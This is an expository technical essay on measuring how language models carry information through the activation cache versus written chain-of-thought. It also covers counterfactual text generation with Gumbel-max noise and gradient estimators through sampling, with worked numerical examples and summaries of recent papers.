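The model had to calculate the value in the equations, so the cache can carry calculated results as well as recalled facts. The transplant changed the answer in 35% of those pairs, but mostly to something other than the donor's answer.

Attention measurements are consistent with this. Without filler, the answer position directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question in one middle layer. With filler, this fell to 3 or 4%, while 18% went to a row of 100 dots, which themselves attended to the question. Models that reason in vectors instead of sampled tokens also seem to rely on the cache. In *SCIT* (2026), replacing the cache at the last reasoning step changed the answer far more often than replacing the current hidden state.

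These experiments show what a model can do when the cache route is the only one available, but not how much it uses that route when it could write the intermediate result down instead.

### Swapping activations in written reasoning

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the model does write its results down. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the model solves by copying the equations, writing "B = 5", substituting, and writing "A = 6". Before the reasoning began, the best probe of Qwen2.5-7B's activations identified the value of B in 51% of problems and the value of A in 18%. During the reasoning, probes identified both values almost every time.

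The researchers then replaced activations with those from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. They kept the original text fixed and let the model choose only the token they were testing. Replacing activations in the reasoning often produced the other problem's answer, while replacing them in the problem statement had little effect. Even the written sub-answer "5" hardly depended on activations at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem statement. The activations that mattered were mostly at the most recent equation stating the necessary numbers.

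The answer changed while the text stayed fixed, but this is weaker evidence for the cache route than it first appears, because the activations at the token "5" also represent the token itself. Replacing them with activations from a "6" in another problem is therefore partly equivalent to editing the text. Replacing activations at dots avoids this difficulty because the dots are the same in both problems. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states carry mixed information of this kind.

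The experiment shows that Qwen relied very little on anything it had worked out while reading the problem. It apparently computed each result when it reached the relevant line and then read the result from that line. However, the reasoning repeated the equations from the problem statement, so replacing one copy at a time could miss an influence that either copy could supply on its own. Some other model families also depended weakly on the problem statement.

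Editing the written numbers directly is also complicated, because the model may not use the edited values. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Schrödinger's CoT* with three-digit additions. They changed one digit in a correct chain of thought, so that "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 =" became "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =". If GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, relied on the edited number, it should continue with 641. It did so only 21.1% of the time at this step.

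The researchers then repeated the edit but forced the model to use attention weights recorded on unedited problems, and it followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With weights recorded on other edited problems, the rate was 14.7%, so freezing the attention wasn't enough to produce the increase. The model seems to detect the inconsistency and get its information from elsewhere. An experimenter who only edits the text would therefore underestimate how much the model normally relies on that number.

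Ignoring an edited number also doesn't prove that the answer came through the cache, because the original 511 is still in the text, immediately before the false 611. At the last step, where the model only had to copy the final sum, it ignored the edit about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in those cases it had determined the answer independently of its written reasoning, but it could also have recomputed the sum from the two numbers still written in the previous line.

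### One hidden state in a direct answer

Researchers can also take a hidden state from the reasoning and insert it into a separate prompt. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two models solve the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K step by step and saved their hidden states, the vectors computed at each token and layer. They then prompted the models to give only the final number, replaced the vector at the prompt's last position with a saved one from the same layer, and let the models generate text.

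Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when answering directly and 84.6% when reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of a very large number of replacements led to the correct answer, even though the original reasoning was often wrong on the difficult ones. But a single replacement succeeded about 20 to 30% of the time, depending on the layer.

As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful replacements from 100 problems and substituted random vectors of the same length. Of these, 20.7% still gave the correct answer. Random vectors therefore averaged about 135 successes per problem, so they might also score highly if one success per problem were enough. But the drop from 100% to 20.7% shows that the vector's content usually mattered.

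The vector seems to have prompted the model to reason in writing rather than supplied the solution. A vector that held the solution should have let the model state the answer at once, but when the model gave only a final answer after a replacement, it was right 10.8% of the time, hardly more often than without any intervention. When the replacement caused it to write out full reasoning despite the instruction, it was right 62.5% of the time. Vectors from verbs worked better than those from the results of calculations (42% against 19%), and vectors from early in the reasoning worked better than later ones. In one successful case, a vector taken at the word "need" made the model begin "need to find out how many days" and then solve the problem in writing.

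The replaced state seems mostly to prompt the model to start reasoning, sometimes with a useful beginning, and the model then reaches the solution through the new text it writes. Much of the intervention's effect therefore passes through the text, even though the intervention starts in the activations. An experiment that changes an activation and then lets the model write freely measures the combined influence of the text and the stored activations.

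A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), reports that rotating one hidden state per question lets a model answer correctly with far fewer tokens, writing out steps only where the question requires them. The model can evidently do some of the work without writing it out. But the researchers derived each rotation from earlier replacements on the same question, sorted by outcome, so the result shows that a well-chosen change can trigger this behavior, not that the model normally works this way.

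### From short problems to long reasoning

Most of the evidence for the cache route comes from problems with a few steps and a definite intermediate value. *Reading Between the Dots* limits its claims to such tasks and leaves open whether models trained to reason at length perform hidden computation while they reason in words.

The model's architecture gives a reason not to extend the filler results to long reasoning. In each layer, attention reads what earlier positions had computed by the layer below. Each read from the cache therefore moves the computation up at least one layer, so a model with 60 layers can make at most 60 such reads in a row. A sampled token enters again at the bottom layer, which resets the count. A calculation with hundreds of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text repeatedly. The filler experiments are consistent with this limit. The intermediate values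 in the equations appeared across the dots in the same order of depth as in a single forward pass without filler. When the model reasoned in words, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

This limit doesn't apply to simple influences that persist. A hint or a name in the prompt stays in the cache, and the model can attend to it again at every step, however long the reasoning becomes. It can bias the next sentence, which then carries the influence through the text, or it can affect the final answer directly. Determining which matters more requires both measurements on the same questions.

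*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) comes closest to this. For several models and tasks, the researchers estimated the direct effect of a professor's hint on the prediction and its indirect effect through the written reasoning. They found that reasoning written under the hint influenced the prediction even when it never mentioned the hint. The indirect effect exceeded the direct one more often in lowering the probability of the other options than in raising that of the hinted answer. The balance between the two routes therefore depends on which outcome we measure, even for one hint.

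The direct effect in that study includes everything the hint does while the reasoning text stays fixed, so it doesn't separate attention to the hint in the prompt from attention to activations that the hint altered at the reasoning tokens. To separate them, researchers would have to keep the prompt and the reasoning text the same and replace only the activations at the reasoning tokens, as in the filler experiments. The *MEMENTO* comparison did something similar for written summaries, but it measured the loss of accuracy, not the effect of any particular cause.

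## What would the model have written with the same random draws?

Suppose the two-choice model has written "A, yes", and we want to know whether it would still have answered "yes" without the feature. Running it again with $x$ set to zero wouldn't settle this, because the sampler would make new random draws, and a new run gives "no" 38% of the time even with the feature.

We have to keep the original run's draws and change only the feature. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's terms to distinguish this from changing the feature and sampling afresh. Fresh sampling makes the change an intervention, while reusing the original draws makes it a counterfactual. They complain that researchers use "counterfactual" loosely. By this definition, the "counterfactual importance" in *Thought Anchors*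 measures an intervention, because its rollouts use fresh draws.

### The Gumbel-max trick

Keeping the draws requires a sampler that we can write as a fixed rule plus random numbers. The sampler described in the first section, which lays the probabilities along a line from 0 to 1, is one example and has the name inverse-transform sampling. Most work on counterfactual text uses another, the Gumbel-max trick. For every token $i$ in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and converts it to Gumbel noise:

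$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

The sampler then picks the token with the largest sum of logit and noise, $z_i + g_i$ (after dividing the logits by the temperature, if it isn't 1). It picks each token with exactly its softmax probability, so the output has the same distribution as with any other correct sampler. Because the noise doesn't depend on the prompt or the network, generation becomes a structural causal model in which the same prompt, network and noise always give the same text.

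In the two-choice model, A has a logit of $x = 0.4$ and B has a logit of 0. If the random draws are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, the noise is 0.37 for A and 0.67 for B. Adding the noise to the logits gives A a total of 0.77 and B a total of 0.67, so the model picks A. If $x$ falls to −0.1 and the noise stays the same, A's total drops to 0.27 and the model picks B.

Other draws would have let A survive the change. If we know only that the model wrote A, we have to average over all the noise that could have produced it. At $x = 0.4$, A wins for 59.9% of the possible noise, and at $x = -0.1$ for 47.5%. All of the noise in the smaller group is also in the larger one, because lowering A's logit can't help it win. So the chance that an observed A becomes B is

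$$\frac{0.599 - 0.475}{0.599} = 0.207$$

With a fresh draw, the model would write B with probability 0.525. If $x$ rises instead, an observed A never changes with the same draws, although a fresh draw could still produce B.

This last property is an example of counterfactual stability, which Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, a paper about evaluating medical treatment policies. Suppose a change alters the probabilities from $p$ to $p'$. Under stability, an observed outcome $i$ can turn into $j$ only if $j$'s probability has grown by a larger factor:

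$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

They prove that the Gumbel-max trick always has this property.

If we remove the feature from the run that produced "A, yes" and keep the noise at both positions, the model still writes A with probability 0.835, and then still writes "yes" with probability 0.978. Otherwise it writes B, and then still writes "yes" with probability 0.187. Overall, the model would still have answered "yes" with probability 0.848. The remaining 0.152 is what Pearl calls the probability of necessity, the chance that the outcome wouldn't have occurred without the cause. So the feature probably wasn't necessary for this particular "yes", even though it raises P(yes) on average.

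### Regenerating a text with its recorded noise

Generating a counterfactual text is easy if the sampler's noise was recorded. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, saved the state of the random number generator at every token. To test an edit, they kept the text up to the edited token and regenerated the rest, restoring the saved state for each later position. Restarting from the original seed wouldn't be enough, because the text before the edit is now part of the input and the first new token would receive the draws that belonged to the first token of the original response.

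In one test, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses her crew. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With fresh draws, the next sentence began to differ after a few words. With the original draws, the story matched the original until the captain sighted the island. Maeve then wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily. In this run, therefore, the name alone changed the ending. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words.

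Chatzi and colleagues then had this model and Ministral 8B Instruct answer 2,000 questions that users had put to chatbots. They replaced one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. They compared the regenerated text with the original by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The regenerated text was closer to the original when it was produced with the original random draws than with fresh ones, for both models and across a range of temperatures.

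This was also true with top-k and top-p sampling, although these cut-offs remove the guarantee of stability. With $k = 2$, for example, a third token can become more likely than the observed one and replace it in the top two. The sampler may then pick the other token from the original pair, even if that token has become less likely.

They also looked for bias by having the models invent census records. Changing the recorded sex to female left the income the same or lowered it for most of the men Llama invented, and the reverse change left it the same or raised it for most of the women. Comparing the original records would not have shown this, because the median incomes of men and women were equal. Fresh draws could also have revealed the average effect, but reusing the recorded noise lets them compare incomes person by person without the extra scatter of new draws.

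### Inferring the noise from a finished text

Usually nobody has saved the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text, using the fact that the chosen token must have had the highest total at its position. The procedure has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Draw noise at random from all the noise that would have produced the observed text.
2. Change the model or the prompt.
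3. Generate again with that noise.

The algorithm first draws the winning total at each position from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$, which is 0.91 for the choice between A and B. It then draws the other tokens' totals, all restricted to values below the winning one. If A wins with a total of 1.20 and B gets 0.90, subtracting the logits leaves noise of 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B. At $x = -0.1$, A's total would be 0.70, so B would win. Another repetition might give noise with which A still wins, and over many repetitions B replaces A 20.7% of the time. The method therefore gives a distribution of counterfactual texts, whereas recorded noise gives only one.

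Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of three ways of changing a model:

- Knowledge editing, with a method called MEMIT, rewrites some of the weights to change one fact. They edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome and, in a separate model, koalas in New Zealand.
- Steering shifts the model's activations as it runs. They steered Llama 3 8B towards honesty, and both Llama and GPT-2 XL from male towards female biographies.
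- Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of following instructions. They compared Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version.

For each comparison, the original model continued the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, and the changed model then regenerated these continuations with the inferred noise. Few of the sentences were related to the intended changes, so a precise change should have left nearly all the continuations as they were. Knowledge editing changed the text least, with edit distances of about 10 to 15% of the text's length, while steering and instruction tuning changed more.

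With the same noise, an unchanged model would reproduce every sentence exactly, apart from rounding errors, so any other difference must start with the change to the model. The koala edit, for instance, moved a species that GPT-2 XL had placed in "south-eastern Mexico" to "south-eastern Switzerland". But the distances don't measure how much of the model changed, since one altered token near the start can redirect the rest of the sentence. The honesty result may also include some effect of instruction tuning, because the steered model's name indicates that it is based on the instruction-tuned Llama.

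The researchers also tested 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, the museum was in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactual versions and still in Paris in 45.4%. Other details often changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founding changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this reflects either side effects of the edit or associations the model already had. The generated text could explain the change without any side effect, because a model that has just written "Rome" is more likely to continue with a pope. We could check by putting "Rome" into the *unedited* model's text and regenerating the rest with the same noise.

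### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

All these results depend on the choice of sampler. Two samplers can give every token the same probability in every context and still imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. Data about which texts the model writes, before or after any change, can't show which answer is right. Statisticians call such a counterfactual "not identifiable".

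Suppose a model grades an essay with one of three tokens, "poor", "fair" or "good". An improvement to the essay changes the probabilities as follows. (The numbers come from an example about medical treatment in Haugh and Singal (2022), *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*.)

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Improved essay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

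The model graded the original essay "fair". We can try the Gumbel-max trick, and inverse-transform sampling with two different vocabulary orders, to find out what it would have written about the improved essay with the same random draws.

| Sampler | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 6% | 67% | 27% |
| Inverse transform, order poor, fair, good | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Inverse transform, order fair, poor, good | 33% | 67% | 0% |

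With the first order, "fair" covers 0.2 to 0.5 for the original essay and 0.2 to 0.4 for the improved one. A third of the draws that gave "fair", those from 0.4 to 0.5, now give "good". With the second order, "fair" shrinks from 0–0.3 to 0–0.2, and draws from 0.2 to 0.3 now give "poor". The order of a vocabulary has no meaning, yet it determines whether improving the essay could have raised or lowered the grade.

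The Gumbel-max row uses a formula from Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*. The probability that token $i$ wins both before and after the change is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \max\left(\frac{p_j}{p_i}, \frac{p'_j}{p'_i}\right)}$$

For "fair" this is 1/(1 + 1 + 3) = 0.2, and dividing by the original probability of 0.3 gives 67%.

### How to choose a sampler

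Oberst and Sontag reply that stability rules out the least plausible samplers. In one of their four-outcome examples, the second outcome occurs, and a change then leaves its probability at 0.25 while lowering the third outcome's from 0.30 to 0.25. With one ordering of the outcomes, inverse-transform sampling still switches from the second outcome to the third, which stability forbids.

When only two tokens are possible, stability alone determines the answer. Under stability, the chance that an observed A becomes B when $x$ falls to −0.1 is 0.207, whereas without any assumption about the noise it could be anywhere from 0.207 to 0.877.

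With three or more tokens, stability can leave a wide range of possible answers. All three rows of the essay table are compatible with it, because "poor" kept its probability while "fair" lost some. Stability fixes the chance that "fair" stays at 67% but allows the chance of "poor" to be anywhere between 0 and 33%. Haugh and Singal use their version of the example to show that stability can permit outcomes it seems designed to exclude. If we know that a better essay never gets a worse grade, even the 6% chance of "poor" from the Gumbel-max trick is too high. They also show that the trick isn't the only stable sampler, a question Oberst and Sontag had left open. They propose computing the lowest and highest answers that any allowed noise model could give.

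Ravfogel and colleagues use choice theory to justify the Gumbel-max trick. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone modeled a choice as picking the option with the highest sum of a fixed value and independent noise. If there are more than two options, the noise has the same distribution for each, and the probabilities must follow a softmax of the fixed values, then the noise has to be Gumbel. This makes the Gumbel-max trick unique among samplers that follow Thurstone's model. But it doesn't show that we should prefer such samplers, and the paper describes using them as an appeal to precedent.

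A third reply applies to language models but not to patients, because an engineer can inspect or replace a model's sampler and record its noise, while nobody knows the noise behind a patient's recovery. Hydari and Iqbal describe inverse-transform sampling as the usual mechanism. However, *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements the Gumbel-max trick. With the actual sampler and its recorded noise, we can run the program again and see what it writes.

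Reusing the same random draws gives a convincing answer for a recorded run, but the result depends on the sampler as well as the network. An engineer could swap the sampler without changing any probability and get a different counterfactual. For texts from an unknown system, such as one behind a company's website, we have to assume a sampler. Reporting a range like Haugh and Singal's would then be more honest than reporting a single number, though nobody in these studies has calculated one for long texts.

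The choice of sampler also affects how large a side effect appears. In the essay example, Gumbel-max sampling changes the grade in 11.8% of all runs, while the lowest rate possible with any sampler is 10%. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single sampler achieves the minimum for every pair of distributions. They propose training the sampler for a chosen purpose, such as reducing the random variation in an estimate. In Chatzi and colleagues' experiments, regenerated texts were closest to the originals with the Gumbel-max trick, less close with inverse-transform sampling, and least close with fresh draws. So some of the edits that Ravfogel and colleagues counted might not occur with a different sampler.

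### When the two texts stop lining up

Even with an agreed sampler, we have to decide which noise belongs to which part of the new text. The methods above match noise by position, so the twentieth token of the new text gets the noise of the twentieth token of the original. If the model now writes a city's name with two tokens instead of one, every later token shifts by one position. The noise that helped select "and" at position 20 stays there, but "and" may now belong at position 21. When the new text is longer than the original, Ravfogel and colleagues draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

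The texts can also become nearly unrelated without any change in length. At $x = -0.1$, if the two-choice model switches from A to B, the noise that originally gave "yes" gives it again with probability 0.179, compared with 0.161 for fresh noise. Reusing the noise therefore makes little difference in the new context. Shared noise is most useful for finding where a change first alters the text. After that point, a single continuation may not be typical of what the model would write, and many rollouts would show that better.

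In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object that keeping the same token doesn't necessarily preserve its meaning. In their example, a model playing an adventure game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, reusing the same random draws would favor the token "2" again, but option 2 would then be to face the animal. We would probably expect a cautious choice in both cases.

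The method first assigns the observed action to a category, such as "cautious" or "courageous". It infers the noise that produced the category, rather than the noise that produced each token, and works out which category the same noise would have produced in the new situation. It then samples an action that fits that category. The method needs many samples from the model but no other access to it. Someone also has to supply the categories or have another language model find them.

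Pona and colleagues compared this with the token-level method on biographies after gender steering and on Reddit comments after a change to the prompt's last token. The table shows how often the most likely category (profession for the biographies, emotion for the comments) differed from the original one.

| Task and model | Abstract, given categories | Token-level, given categories | Abstract, discovered categories | Token-level, discovered categories |
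|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | 4% | 40% | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 32% | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% | 41% | 67% |

The abstract method keeps the category much more often, but the comparison favors it because its procedure uses the same categories that the test measures. Keeping the category is also not always desirable. If steering a model's biographies towards women also changes the professions in them, an auditor would want to find that side effect, and this method would mostly hide it. The abstract method suits a question about what a cautious agent would have done elsewhere, while the token-level method is better for finding out what a modified program would have written.

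When a new scene in the game experiments had more options than the old one, there was no noise for the extra options, so Pona and colleagues set their noise to zero. This problem arises because the sampler is limited to the listed options. A sampler that draws noise for the whole vocabulary has a value for the token "3" even if the original scene had no third option.

### Fewer samples for the same comparison

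Shared noise is also useful when we only want an average effect. Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this coupled generation: two models, or two versions of one model, answer the same prompts with the same noise. If $R$ and $R'$ are their scores, the variances are related by

$$\text{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R - R') = \text{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R - R') + 2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R, R')$$

If the two tend to succeed and fail on the same draws, their covariance is positive, and sharing the draws reduces the variance of the difference without changing its average.

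In the two-choice model, removing the feature lowers P(yes) by 9.4 points. With separate draws, the difference between a run with the feature and a run without it has a variance of 0.485. With shared noise, the variance is only 0.085, because the two runs differ only in the 9.4% of pairs where "yes" changes to "no". For 100 pairs, the standard error is therefore 2.9 points with shared noise and 7.0 with separate draws. Separate draws would need about 570 pairs to reach 2.9 points.

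With real models, the saving from shared noise depends on how similar the models are. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about college computer science. With shared noise, they needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same estimation error of about 0.034. For more similar models, the saving reached 75%. For very different models, the correlation was close to zero and there was almost no saving. Shared noise should also help resampling studies that compare a model before and after a small change, but it should help less after an edit that leads to very different text.

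The objection about identifiability mostly doesn't apply to this use of shared noise. Each model's output distribution is the same under any correct sampler, so a poor choice of sampler may waste samples but can't bias the estimated average difference.

Win rates are another matter, because they depend on which outputs the evaluator pairs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with a preferred answer and one alternative. Three models give the preferred answers with these probabilities:

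| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 |

With separate draws, model 3 has the highest average win rate and model 1 the lowest. With shared noise, model 1 comes first, followed by model 3 and model 2. More samples wouldn't remove this disagreement, because a win rate counts ties the same as losses and shared noise produces more ties. Subtracting losses from wins would rank the models in the order of their averages under both methods.

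Sharing the noise also changed the ranking of real models when GPT-4o judged their answers to 500 chat questions. With separate draws, Llama 3.1 8B and a compressed 8-bit version of it tied for first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original model ranked first alone. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that some apparent advantages in ordinary rankings may come from the randomness of generation. But while a win rate with separate draws depends only on the models' probabilities and the judge, one with shared noise also depends on the choice of sampler.

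## Can a derivative be taken through the random choice?

Reusing the random draws makes it easier to compare two versions of a model, but each comparison tests only one change, and a network has many thousands of internal quantities we might want to test. Backpropagation would give the derivatives for all of them in one backward pass if it could differentiate through the sampling step. It can't do that for a single run, but the average result over many runs changes smoothly with the feature's strength $x$, so we can try to estimate the derivative of that average.

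Averaging the derivatives of the single runs doesn't work. Let $f$ be 1 if a run ends in "yes" and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ stand for the run's random draws. Then

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,u)\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{d}{dx}f(x,u)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the draws. In the two-choice model, the left side is 0.2275 and the right side is zero, because each run's outcome is a step function of $x$. Backpropagation through finished texts does slightly better because it uses the probability of "yes" instead of the sampled answer. Its average is 0.0587, which is the cache route alone. More runs would only make these wrong values more precise. As Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, explain, we can swap the derivative and the average only if the outcome changes continuously with $x$ for every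 fixed draw.

We could also raise $x$ slightly and run the model again. If we raise it from 0.40 to 0.41, we need about 9 million pairs of runs with separate draws to estimate the derivative with a standard error of 10%. Using the same noise in both runs of a pair reduces this to about 44,000. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) points out that with separate draws the variance grows without limit as the change in $x$ shrinks. A larger change needs far fewer runs, but each pair still tests only one feature.

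### Weighting outcomes by the slope of the log-probability

The score-function estimator, which machine learning researchers often call REINFORCE, never differentiates the outcome. It multiplies each run's outcome by the derivative of the text's log-probability:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}\Big[f \cdot \frac{d}{dx}\log P(\text{text})\Big]$$

This follows from ordinary calculus. The derivative of a text's probability, $dP/dx$, equals $P$ times the derivative of $\log P$. Multiplying each text's derivative by its outcome and summing over all texts gives the right side of the formula. The outcome can be any score, such as a person's rating of the text.

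For the run "A, yes", the derivative of the log-probability is 0.401 for A plus 0.050 for "yes", or 0.451 in total. The table shows all four runs. Its last column subtracts 0.618, the average outcome, from $f$ before multiplying.

| Run | Probability | Slope of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, yes | 0.539 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.172 |
| A, no | 0.060 | −0.049 | 0 | 0.030 |
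| B, yes | 0.079 | −0.198 | −0.198 | −0.075 |
| B, no | 0.322 | −0.698 | 0 | 0.431 |

The probability-weighted average of each column of estimates is the true derivative, 0.2275. But the estimate from a single run is very noisy. Without the subtraction, its standard deviation is 0.247, which is larger than the derivative, so we need about 118 runs to get a standard error of 10% of the derivative.

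The number we subtract is called a baseline. Subtracting it doesn't change the average, because the slopes in the third column average to zero. With the expected outcome, 0.618, as the baseline, runs that end in "no" also contribute information, and 48 runs are enough. A baseline of 0.418 needs only 27 runs, because the best baseline gives more weight to runs with steep slopes. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the expected outcome as the baseline with the lowest variance, which isn't quite right here.

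We can reduce the noise further by sampling only the reasoning token and computing the probability of "yes" directly. The estimate then has two terms. The first measures the text route. It multiplies the slope of the reasoning token's log-probability by P(yes) after that token, and it averages 0.1688. The second measures the cache route. It is the ordinary derivative with the text held fixed, and it averages 0.0587. With the 0.618 baseline, this version needs 14 runs.

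*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the same split to train language models. The first term rewards a sampled chain of thought for making the correct answer probable, and the second directly increases the probability of that answer given that chain of thought. Schulman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a split works for programs that combine random choices with differentiable steps. They also show how to write the estimator as an ordinary function that standard software can differentiate. One backward pass per run then gives an estimate for every feature in the network.

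The length of real texts makes this difficult. Suppose the model makes 100 further choices that depend on the feature as strongly as the choice between A and B does, but don't affect the answer. Each adds noise to the slope of the log-probability, and the number of runs needed rises from 48 to about 11,000. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables.

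This noise is a bigger problem for explanation than for training. Training can use a rough gradient at each step, as long as the steps go the right way on average, but in an explanation the value of the derivative is the result. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) calls low variance essential for this reason.

The log-probabilities must also come from the distribution the sampler used, including its temperature. The formula requires these probabilities to change continuously with $x$, so the estimator misses the jumps caused by top-k and top-p cut-offs.

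### Mixing the candidate tokens

A different approach is to replace the choice with something smooth. The Gumbel-softmax method uses the same totals of logit and noise, $z_i + g_i$, as the Gumbel-max trick, but takes their softmax instead of picking the largest:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The network's input is then a mixture of embeddings weighted by the shares $y_i$, so ordinary backpropagation works. A second temperature, $\tau$, controls how sharp the mixture is. If A has a total of 0.77 and B has 0.67, A's share is 52.5% at $\tau = 1$ and 73.1% at $\tau = 0.1$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the mixture approaches a single token.

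However, a normal language model never reads mixtures during training. *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding* (2017) found that errors from mixed embeddings build up during generation, and that later words deteriorate even at a small $\tau$. According to *CoTS* (2026), a method for choosing which tokens to mix, repeatedly feeding mixtures to an unmodified model can make its output unstable or repetitive. In *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models to reason with mixtures, training collapsed when the researchers raised $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.25. They attribute the collapse to mixtures outside the range of embeddings the model learned to read.

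The straight-through estimator avoids feeding mixtures to the model. It samples a real token during generation, so the text is the same as usual. Only in the backward pass does it pretend that the token changes as smoothly as its probability. (A variant uses the Gumbel-softmax shares for the backward pass.)

The straight-through estimate still requires the derivative of the answer with respect to a mixture, which our two-choice model doesn't define. Suppose the logit difference between "yes" and "no" changes evenly as the mixture moves from B to A. The slope of P(yes) is then 0.571 at B and 0.323 at A, although the whole step from B to A raises P(yes) by 0.702. The straight-through estimate therefore averages 0.160 instead of 0.2275. Its standard deviation is only 0.046, but more runs won't correct the average.

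If P(yes) changed evenly along the path, the estimate would average exactly 0.2275. Two models could therefore generate every text with the same probability and respond to $x$ in the same way, yet get different straight-through attributions, because the method depends on how they would respond to inputs that neither ever receives. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the bias is small when the rest of the program responds almost linearly to the choice. A language model seems unlikely to respond linearly to a change from "Algebraically" to "Geometrically".

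*Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that the Gumbel-softmax variant has a setting, $\tau$, for which smaller values give less bias but more variance. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step. At $\tau = 0.1$, the average estimate was close to the true derivative, but single estimates varied enormously. At $\tau = 1$, single estimates agreed well with one another, but their average moved further from the true derivative with every step. A value of 0.5 worked well for 50 steps, but a chain of thought can have thousands, and we usually don't know the true derivative, which we would need to tune $\tau$ in this way.

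### Following the flips

Arya and colleagues keep the choice discrete and get the correct average. Their method, the stochastic derivative, accounts separately for the few runs in which a tiny increase in $x$ flips the choice:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}[X] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta + w\,(Y - X)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the run's output and $\delta$ is its ordinary derivative. The weight $w$ is the rate at which the run flips to a different outcome as $x$ rises, and $Y$ is the output after the flip. A predecessor of this idea, smoothed perturbation analysis, dates from the 1980s and averages over the possible jumps. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) describes this earlier technique as an unbiased estimate based on conditional averages.

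In the two-choice model, only runs that wrote B can flip to A when $x$ rises. P(A) grows at a rate of 0.240, and B runs make up 0.401 of the total, so each B run flips at a rate of 0.240 / 0.401 = 0.599. A flip raises P(yes) from 0.198 to 0.900, a difference of 0.702. Averaged over all runs, the text route therefore contributes 0.240 × 0.702 = 0.169. The ordinary derivative $\delta$ adds the contribution of the cache route.

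To get the 0.900 for a run that wrote B, we have to put A into the text and run the model again. In a longer text, we also have to regenerate everything after the flipped token. Arya and colleagues' chain rule likewise takes the alternative output of one step and reruns the later steps from there. We can ignore runs in which two choices flip independently, because the chance of that shrinks with the square of the change in $x$.

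A chain of thought has thousands of positions where a flip could occur, and following all of them would take far too much computation. Arya and colleagues keep one possible flip, selected at random in proportion to its weight. The estimate stays correct on average but becomes noisier. For a language model, each run would require about one extra continuation.

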